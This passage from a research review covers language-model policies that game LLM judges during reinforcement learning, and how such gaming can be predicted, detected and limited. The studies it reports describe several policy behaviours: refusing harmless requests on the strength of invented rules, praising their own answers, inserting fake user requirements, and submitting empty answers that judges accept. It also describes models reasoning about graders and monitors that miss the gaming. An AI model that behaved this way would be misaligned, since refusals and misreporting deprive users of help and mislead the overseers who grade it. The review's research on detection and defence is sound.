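In two other studies, the choice of judge hardly mattered. *QUBRIC* (2026) kept the rubrics fixed and varied the judge. Training with a 32B judge, a 235B judge or a proprietary one produced policies of similar quality, though the proprietary judge encouraged longer responses. A precise criterion may leave the judge so little discretion that extra ability doesn't help. However, a language model also graded the final policies, and it could have missed the same faults as the three judges.

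*DRT* (2026) is closer to dense rewards, because its judge compares the policy's intermediate reasoning with reference reasoning for the same problem. Rewards from judges of different families had correlations of 0.94 to 0.95 on responses from the start, middle and end of training. Neither the judge's size nor its family had much effect on the trained policy's accuracy, which was measured partly on tests with answer keys, such as GSM8K. These results are encouraging for step-level judging, but the method needs reference reasoning, which developers rarely have for open-ended tasks.

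### Judges that reason before they score

Most of these judges gave their verdicts directly or used a reference. For open-ended tasks, an obvious improvement is to have the judge reason before giving a verdict. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general instructions, such as requests for an essay.

Liu and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight reasoning model, as the gold-standard judge to score responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores, either directly or after reasoning. The reasoning judges were first trained to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, then rewarded for predicting its scores accurately. Liu and colleagues then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the small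 judges for up to 1,200 steps.

The next table shows each judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge on fixed responses (100 is perfect, 0 is chance) and the gold-standard judge's scores for the final policies.

| Training judge | Agreement | Final gold-standard scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, direct, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 85.1 | Low |
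| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Very high |

A judge's agreement with the gold standard was a very poor predictor of whether the policy would game it. The 14B direct judge agreed with the gold standard slightly more than the 4B reasoning judge did, but the policies trained on it still followed the pattern of 2022. The training judge gave most of them the maximum score of 9, while the gold-standard judge's scores fell. Larger direct judges raised the peak gold-standard score and delayed the fall, but the score eventually fell with all of them. Rubrics written by the gold-standard judge didn't prevent the fall, and neither did penalties of various sizes for moving away from the starting policy.

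How much the judge reasoned also mattered. An 8B judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning per response was gamed badly. Training against one that wrote about 200 tokens produced better policies, and training against one that wrote about 980 produced the best, at least by the gold-standard judge's scores.

Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 responses from the Llama 3.1 8B policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge, and all of them used the same strategy. The policy refused harmless requests, justified the refusals with rules it had made up, and added favourable assessments of its own response. The gold-standard judge treated the invented rules as real and gave these responses high scores. Its prompt already included a warning about responses designed to win a high score, and rewriting the instructions several times to counter this strategy didn't help.

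The policy found the strategy late. Its gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. This fits the observation in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) that training can reinforce only the flaws a policy happens to sample.

### When the evaluators fall for it too

The non-answers also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts, in which GPT-4.1 compares each response with a baseline model's. The 8B policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3, but only 39.1% on the harder technical prompts.

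A second policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, did even better. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. It learned to add requirements to the task that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. Both policies started from Llama 3.1 8B. Policies that started from the other two models did not score as high on Arena-Hard, so the result isn't inevitable.

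These scores would normally count as strong evidence of success. The training reward rose, as did the scores from a much larger judge and from an independent benchmark graded by another company's model. Only reading the responses revealed the failure. With the direct judges, the gold-standard judge's scores fell, which made the failure obvious.

The imitation stage probably explains the difference. The 4B reasoning judges trained with and without it differed by less than one point in agreement, but only the policy trained against the judge with it learned to game the gold-standard judge too. By learning to reason like gpt-oss-120b, the small judge seems to have acquired its weaknesses as well as its skill, so a policy that learned to exploit the small judge also learned to exploit the large one.

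*Text2Grad* similarly trains its 8B judge on GPT-4o's critiques. If the models that grade AlpacaEval and MT-Bench share GPT-4o's weaknesses, those weaknesses could account for part of *Text2Grad*'s gains on the two benchmarks. Its gain on ARC-Challenge doesn't depend on a grader. With *Grad2Reward*, if a made-up rule led the judge to score a response highly, the words stating the rule would probably receive the most credit. Nobody has tested either possibility.

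### How far do the mistakes transfer?

The judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment had copied their gold standard, but gaming can also transfer between judges with no such connection. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a Qwen3 4B policy on its own verdicts about its solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The share of solutions the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then had other models judge the wrong solutions from before and after training.

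| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted, % (before → after) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the training judge | 65 → 91 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57 → 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 → 57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76 → 92 |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44 → 55 |

The policy had never trained against the last three judges or the panel, yet it got better at fooling all of them. Accuracy was so low because Zhou kept the policy from reasoning before it answered, which left many wrong solutions to exploit. When the policy could reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and the judge's acceptance rate ended only 9 points above the true accuracy.

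Wang found less transfer from weak judges than from strong ones. Wrong solutions that fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama 3.2 3B, while those that fooled the 3B and 7B judges closed between 7% and 36% of the gap between Llama's false-positive rate and 100%. The 7B figures are inflated because some of those solutions were actually correct. The direction still makes sense, because other models can catch mistakes that only a weak judge would miss, but a mistake that gets past a strong judge is more likely to get past them too.

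Studies of ordinary, untrained responses suggest the same. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

Adding judges therefore helps less than one would expect. If n judges make errors with an average pairwise correlation of ρ, a standard formula for the number of independent judges they are worth is

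$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even those from different companies. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons between two systems, one system seemed significantly better only because the calculation ignored the judges' shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine is worth about two independent votes. Training should make this problem worse, because the policy produces more of whatever the judges accept. When Zhou used the unanimous panel as the training reward, the share of wrong solutions the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

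Making the judge commit to its own answer did help. When told to recheck the solution, the Qwen3 4B judge still accepted 72% of the wrong ones. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's solution throughout. The judge could already solve 93% of these problems, but it had been following the solution it was shown. This method depends on the judge's ability to solve the problems. On programming problems, it made a 1.7B judge slightly worse because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

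It also depends on the judge being able to check the policy's answer against its own. In mathematics, the judge can write "41" and see that the policy wrote "31". A judge of essays can write its own essay first, but the policy's essay can differ from it without being worse. GPT-4.1 was instructed to write its own response before judging Arena-Hard's technical prompts, and the policy with invented requirements still scored 86.2%.

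## Can gaming be predicted, noticed and limited?

A developer can often predict which of a judge's known flaws a policy will exploit first by measuring how often the policy already produces outputs that trigger each flaw and how often the judge wrongly accepts them. Gaming also tends to be visible in the training logs. Limiting it is harder, because the measures that work best depend on something outside the judge, such as a reference answer or a source of facts.

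### Answers with nothing in them

Some judges accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The policy stopped solving problems and wrote only a generic phrase of the kind that introduces a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5 72B, kept rewarding it despite having a reference answer to compare with each response. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply.

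The researchers then tried ten empty responses, some of them only a punctuation mark, on a range of judges. GPT-4o accepted them up to 53.6% of the time and Claude 4 up to 57.7%, depending on the response and test set. Newer judges do better, but not reliably. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin tried 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer on two models from 2026. Qwen3.8 27B accepted each kind on at most 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6 35B rejected nearly all of them, but accepted a lone symbol on 84.7% of problems.

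Knowing what a judge accepts isn't enough to predict what a policy will learn. Huang and colleagues, who studied checkers for mathematics, found that their original checker failed many tests of what it would accept, yet the policy they trained with it never gamed it. When they trained with the fine-tuned version of the checker, the policy began writing single symbols and long strings of gibberish after about 450 steps.

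### Which flaw will the policy find first?

Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge then rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin therefore multiply the two rates. If the policy produces N responses per training step, p is the share that follow the pattern, and f is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern, its exposure is

$$E = N\,p\,f,$$

the expected number of rewarded responses of that kind per step.

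Suppose a policy produces 256 responses per step. In 2% of them, it claims special authority for its answer but gives no answer, and the judge accepts 61% of these. In another 1%, it announces a proof but doesn't provide one, and the judge accepts 90% of these. The first pattern is rewarded about 3.1 times per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.61), and the second about 2.3 times. The first should therefore spread sooner, even though the judge accepts a higher percentage of the second.

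To test this, the researchers trained a 1.5B policy on mathematics with GRPO, using seven judges. Ordinary policies rarely write such answers. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the base model fitted any of the 14 patterns, so the researchers planted them. They fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, but replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of these with examples of each pattern, rotating the shares among the patterns between runs. They then measured how often the policy produced each pattern in 4,000 sampled responses, about 5% of the number in one training run.

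A pattern counted as exploited once wrong answers of that kind that were accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and was the policy's most common pattern in only two.

Measured by AUC, exposure has a smaller advantage over testing the judge alone. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure separated exploited patterns from the rest with an AUC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the false-positive rate alone. A developer who tests only the judge can therefore still learn a good deal about which patterns are dangerous, but will be less sure which comes first.

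Exposure also gives a rough date. The step t at which exploitation set in followed the fitted line

$$\ln t = 5.64 - 1.03\,\ln E,$$

which gives step 88 for an exposure of 3.1 and step 119 for 2.3. Six further runs planted only two patterns each, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and the worked example above follows one of these settings. The pattern with the higher exposure won every time. It did so at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, which was early but within the 90% range that the researchers had recorded beforehand.

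### Where the prediction stops working

The planting is the main limitation. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs. Without planting, the total would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted everything, and the three unplanted control runs showed no gaming. The results therefore show which pattern wins once a policy produces several fairly often, but not how a policy comes to produce them. The method also needs a list of patterns to measure, and few developers would have listed the invented rules that fooled the gold-standard judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

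Exposure also doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In four of the six two-pattern runs, the pattern that the judge accepted less often won. In three of those four, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300.

GRPO's baseline, the group's average reward, explains why. At the start, the judge accepted about a fifth of the policy's responses, so a pattern with a 61% acceptance rate did far better than average. Once that pattern fills most of the group, the average approaches 61% and the pattern stops gaining. A pattern with a 90% acceptance rate still gains if the policy still produces it. In the fourth run the policy no longer did, and the first pattern to become dominant remained so. For a long training run, the judge's false-positive rates may therefore matter more than the first prediction suggests.

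### Why hard prompts are riskier

All the gaming in the main runs happened on hard prompts. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight responses, with a reward of 1 for each. An accepted response then has an advantage of

$$\hat A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

The 7 appears because this training code divides the squared deviations by 7 instead of 8 when it computes the standard deviation. A response gets 2.47 if it is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, but only 0.54 if it is one of six. On a prompt that the policy can rarely solve, the only accepted response may well be an exploit, and the update then reinforces it more than four times as strongly as if the judge had accepted six.

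An exploit also has to do better than the policy's ordinary answers. Its average advantage is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

If a pattern fools the judge 61% of the time, this value is about 1.0 on hard prompts, where the judge accepts 20% of responses. On easy prompts, where the judge accepts 64%, the value is −0.06, so training slightly discourages the pattern.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin compared 12 pairs of training runs that were identical except that one used hard prompts and the other easy ones. The starting policy had solved each hard prompt once or twice in eight attempts and each easy one five to seven times. In seven pairs, the policy gamed the judge on the hard prompts but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The two sets of prompts came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Skipping the division by the standard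 deviation, as some versions of GRPO do, would shrink the difference in advantage, but an accepted response would still get about 0.8 on hard prompts and 0.35 on easy ones.

Leaving out hard prompts would lower the risk, but it would also remove the problems the policy can't yet solve. A less drastic precaution is to sample accepted responses to the hardest prompts and read those first.

### Giving a judge a known bias

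Real judges have many biases at once, and their developers rarely know when a policy began to exploit one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a test environment that avoids both problems. One judge scores each response against a rubric. A second judge checks for one chosen feature and adds 0.5 to the score if it finds it. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on either general instructions or medical conversations from HealthBench, with one feature per run.

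Six of the eight runs led to gaming. The researchers suspect that in the other two, the policy produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it, which fits the idea of exposure.

CHERRL defines the onset of gaming as the first step at which two smoothed curves have both passed their thresholds. One curve is the average gap between the biased score and the score without the bonus, and the other is the share of high-scoring responses that contain the feature. Because the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, the researchers try 12 pairs and take the most common result. The gap is half the share of responses that earn the bonus, so both curves measure how common the feature has become. Onset can occur without a fall in the unbiased score, so it marks when the policy adopts the bias, not necessarily when quality suffers.

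The timing depended on how often the feature accompanied good work early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps. If a third of poor responses praise themselves (odds of 0.5) and a fifth of good ones do (odds of 0.25), the ratio is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5.

| Training prompts | Feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
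| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

A likely explanation is that when training reinforces good responses, it also reinforces whatever tends to come with them. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only three runs per set of prompts and the features differ in other ways too. For example, the fixed format spread much more slowly than the others after its onset, and Qwen3 4B produced it in only 66% of attempts when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

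On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. The policies trained with the other two biases scored 44.4 and 43.2. A developer who compared them only with the untrained model would have seen a small improvement and missed that they scored three or four points lower than the policy trained without a bias.

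General benchmarks were little help in noticing the gaming. The policy that learned to praise itself on general instructions scored lower than the policy trained without a bias on IFBench (23.7 compared with 33.3), but higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 compared with 8.5), where a language model compares responses.

### Finding the onset in the logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for gaming in training logs. It can read the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares responses from early and late in training, proposes a shortcut that might explain the difference, writes code to measure how common that shortcut is, and narrows down the training step at which it began to spread rapidly.

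In five of the six runs with gaming, the best version came within 16 steps of the reference onset. In the sixth, which used the fixed format, it was 82 steps late but still within the range that the different thresholds gave. The best version's average error was 20 steps, compared with 33 to 70 for Claude Code, a general coding agent, depending on which of four underlying models it used. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the gaming in three of the six runs, and showing them the scores didn't help. A little self-praise at the end of a response looks normal unless the reader can see that nearly all recent responses end that way.

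All six of these runs contained gaming, so they can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one added bias. Because the agent relies on comparing early responses with late ones, it may be much better at working out afterwards when a problem began than at stopping a run in time.

Simpler checks can run continuously. Monitoring for a sudden fall in response length would have caught the empty answers that Zhao and colleagues saw. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 1,000 responses at each checkpoint, and the gap between its grades and the training reward showed that the model being trained was gaming their fine-tuned checker. This comparison works only while the second grader isn't fooled too.

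A policy's written reasoning can also reveal reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale for the exploit. A monitor that reads only the reasoning could miss the other 28%, which included no such rationale.

### What laboratories report about graders in training

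Companies have found that their models reason about graders during real training. OpenAI reports that o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about how a task is rewarded, graded or overseen over parts of their reinforcement learning.

A model can think about a grader without obeying it, so *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI) measures how much a model's beliefs about a grader's preferences affect its behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward one style of Python code and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy uses the first style 80% of the time and the second copy uses it 30% of the time, the difference of 50 percentage points measures how strongly the model favours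 the grader's preference over the users'.

They applied this test to checkpoints from a training run of o3 that included no safety training. The margin tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while results on similar tests without a grader changed little. Whether the documents described graders as rewarding honesty also affected a late checkpoint's honesty much more than an early one's. To check the method, they measured the margin for gpt-oss-120b, which was 33 points normally and 86 after training that taught the model to game rewards.

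According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The card for Claude Fable 5 says that the model increasingly keeps track of whether it can exploit its environment for reward, and that this can affect its behaviour. These findings concern graders and training environments in general, so they aren't direct evidence of policies gaming a language-model judge. Anthropic also writes that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that the company is fixing or removing training environments that encourage it.

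Exposure may become less useful if a policy does reason about its judge. The calculation assumes that the policy first produces an exploit by chance, at a rate a developer can measure beforehand. A policy that works out what the judge rewards could produce a new exploit deliberately, although nobody has tested this with exposure.

### Rules that accept and rules that veto

A rule-based check can work beside a judge in two ways, only one of which limits gaming. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the language model judged only the answers that a program had failed to match. The program was almost never wrong when it accepted an answer, but it accepted only 86% of correct answers on average because it missed equivalent answers in other formats. Adding the model raised the policy's average score by 2.3 points and lengthened training by 25.7%.

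This arrangement can only add acceptances, so any exploit that fools the model still earns a reward. This is how the policy could game the fine-tuned checker even when it was used alongside a program.

The alternative is to give the program a veto, so that a response earns a reward only if it passes both the program's check and the judge's. Wahi recommends this after several months of running systems that automatically rewrite prompts. In one case, the system replaced a judge's entire scoring criteria with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's output, so it fell back on a default score of 3 out of 5. Because 3 was closer to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt.

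Wahi now lets mechanical checks overrule the judge's approval, but never lets the judge overrule the checks. He also includes test cases that a system can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. These are field observations from prompt rewriting, where no model's weights change. Repeated attempts can still lead the optimiser to satisfy the judge instead of doing the task.

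A veto rule blocks only the patterns its developer anticipated. Lyu, Zhao and Qin repeated four of their runs with one pattern blocked by a rule. In two, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the same pattern won as in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the original winner, and another pattern replaced it with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would win in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, hardly more than the 26% for the policy's ordinary answers, so adopting it would have increased the reward very little. Rules are easy to add, but if a developer adds them one at a time, the policy may keep adopting new patterns soon after each one is blocked.

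### Making a judge harder to fool

Zhao and colleagues trained judges to reject empty answers. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The next table shows how often several judges accepted the ten empty responses, on average and in the worst combination of response and test set.

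| Judge | Average, % | Worst case, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, reasoning and five votes | 50.9 | 97.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning and five votes | 40.4 | 91.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained as a checker | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained as a checker with empty answers | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The hardened judge agreed with people about as well as before. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training as a checker, which had already lowered the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The extra examples mainly helped with the worst cases. The ten test responses weren't in the training data, so the judge hadn't just memorized which responses to reject, but it had still learned to reject only one kind of exploit.

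Reasoning and voting made the 7B judge much easier to fool. Liu and colleagues found that judges that reason at length produced better policies, as scored by the gold-standard judge, but their task was different. The 7B judge compared answers with a reference, which needs little reasoning, and the extra text gives a misleading response more chances to steer the judge.

The prompt's wording may matter as much as the training. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 72B with other patterns, and it accepted them only 1.2% of the time on average. Their prompt left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their own prompt, the same model's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-domain questions. Removing the question requires no extra training, but it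 works only where the judge can compare two answers without knowing the question.

Another option is a checker trained for the task that gives its verdict directly. Huang and colleagues trained a policy against xVerify, a checker with 3 billion parameters, and the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout. Lyu, Zhao and Qin also saw no gaming in any run with its smaller version. But such a checker needs a reference answer, and because it writes no critique, it can't identify which words are wrong.

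### Panels, distance penalties and debate

A developer without a reference answer has fewer options, one of which is to use several judges. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, and the policy in Zhou's experiment learned to fool even a unanimous panel. Each additional judge also requires another evaluation of every response.

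A penalty on the KL divergence from the starting policy requires far fewer resources. It slows the policy's movement towards both exploits and better answers. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off as more stable training with less exploration. The penalty also failed to prevent gaming in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

Debate helps the judge instead of restricting the policy. Models argue opposing sides, so each has a reason to point out the other's errors. Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with a single policy and a frozen judge. However, the models have to generate extra text, and the judge has to read it and still recognise which side is right.

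### Critics that train against the policy

RLAC removes the final decision from the language model altogether. For each response, a critic proposes one criterion that the response probably fails, such as a false claim in a biography or a test case that breaks a program. An external validator then checks that criterion. If the response does fail, the critic gets the reward, and otherwise the policy does. The two train together towards

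$$\max_{\text{policy}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[R],$$

where R is 1 if the response meets the criterion that the critic chose and 0 if it doesn't. The policy therefore has to avoid every fault that the critic can find, instead of doing well on average.

Wu and colleagues tested this on short biographies, with a validator that looked up claims in Wikipedia. The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B and eight-sentence texts.

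| Training | Share of facts correct | Correct facts per text | Validator checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | 22.5 | – |
| Reward model | 0.723 | 23.3 | – |
| Checking every fact | 0.867 | 25.1 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 0.889 | 24.3 | 76,800 |

RLAC needed less than a fifth as many checks as the method that verified every fact. Its texts contained slightly fewer correct facts but also fewer false ones. The same tool checked facts in training and in the test, so the policy may have learned some of the tool's quirks, and the test set covered only 50 people. On programming, where the validator ran the critic's test cases, RLAC had the best average score of the methods compared, using 9% of the training data.

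This approach requires training a second model and having a validator that can check individual claims, such as a program that looks up birth dates. Much of the work developers want a judge for can't be checked this way, such as deciding whether a reply to a worried patient is reassuring.

A developer can also retrain the judge between rounds. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, do this with the self-teacher method. The judge learns from people's written reasons for preferring one response, and these give separate credit to the tokens where it chooses its criteria. These judges were 2 to 9 points more accurate on subjective tasks than judges trained only on whether the verdict was right. However, that accuracy was measured on fixed responses, and Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned checker showed that such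 accuracy can be a poor guide to resistance to gaming. Updating the judge during a run also changes what the reward measures, which makes a rising reward curve harder to interpret.

### What token-level rewards add to the job

All of these tests of gaming used one reward per response, so they need some adaptation for dense rewards. To measure exposure, for example, a developer would need to count marked tokens as well as responses. If an empty answer gets a single reward, repeating the trick within the same response adds nothing, but when a judge marks spans and the training code adds up the marks, each repetition adds reward. Suppose the policy writes a five-token phrase of self-praise in 2% of its 256 responses, and the judge marks it as good 60% of the time. That gives about 15 rewarded tokens per step, or 46 if the policy writes the phrase three times in each of those responses. The threshold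 of 1.92 from the original experiments therefore wouldn't apply.

The total reward can also rise while the average reward per token falls. If responses grow from 400 tokens to 800 and the average falls from 0.03 to 0.02, the total rises from 12 to 16. The logs should therefore record length and reward per token separately. They also need a trusted measure of quality, because in Xie and colleagues' run with a heavy step penalty, length and reward per token both rose while accuracy fell.

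Dense rewards make it easier to find which feature of a response earns the extra score. CHERRL's agent has to guess, but with marked spans, a developer can list the phrases that receive the most reward at each checkpoint and look for any that have suddenly become common. A phrase that appears in answers to unrelated prompts is especially suspect.

A veto that rejects a response should also cancel the positive marks inside it, because otherwise training can still reward the policy for them. For scores on reasoning steps, using the lowest score and mixing in some problems with checkable answers protects against padding and empty replies.

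RLAC's critic comes close to providing token-level marks that a developer could trust. It names one claim in a response, and the policy loses its reward only if a validator confirms that the claim is false. RLAC applies this result to the whole response, but a training method could instead penalize only the words of that claim. Each negative mark would then be as reliable as the validator, though the critic could still miss faults.
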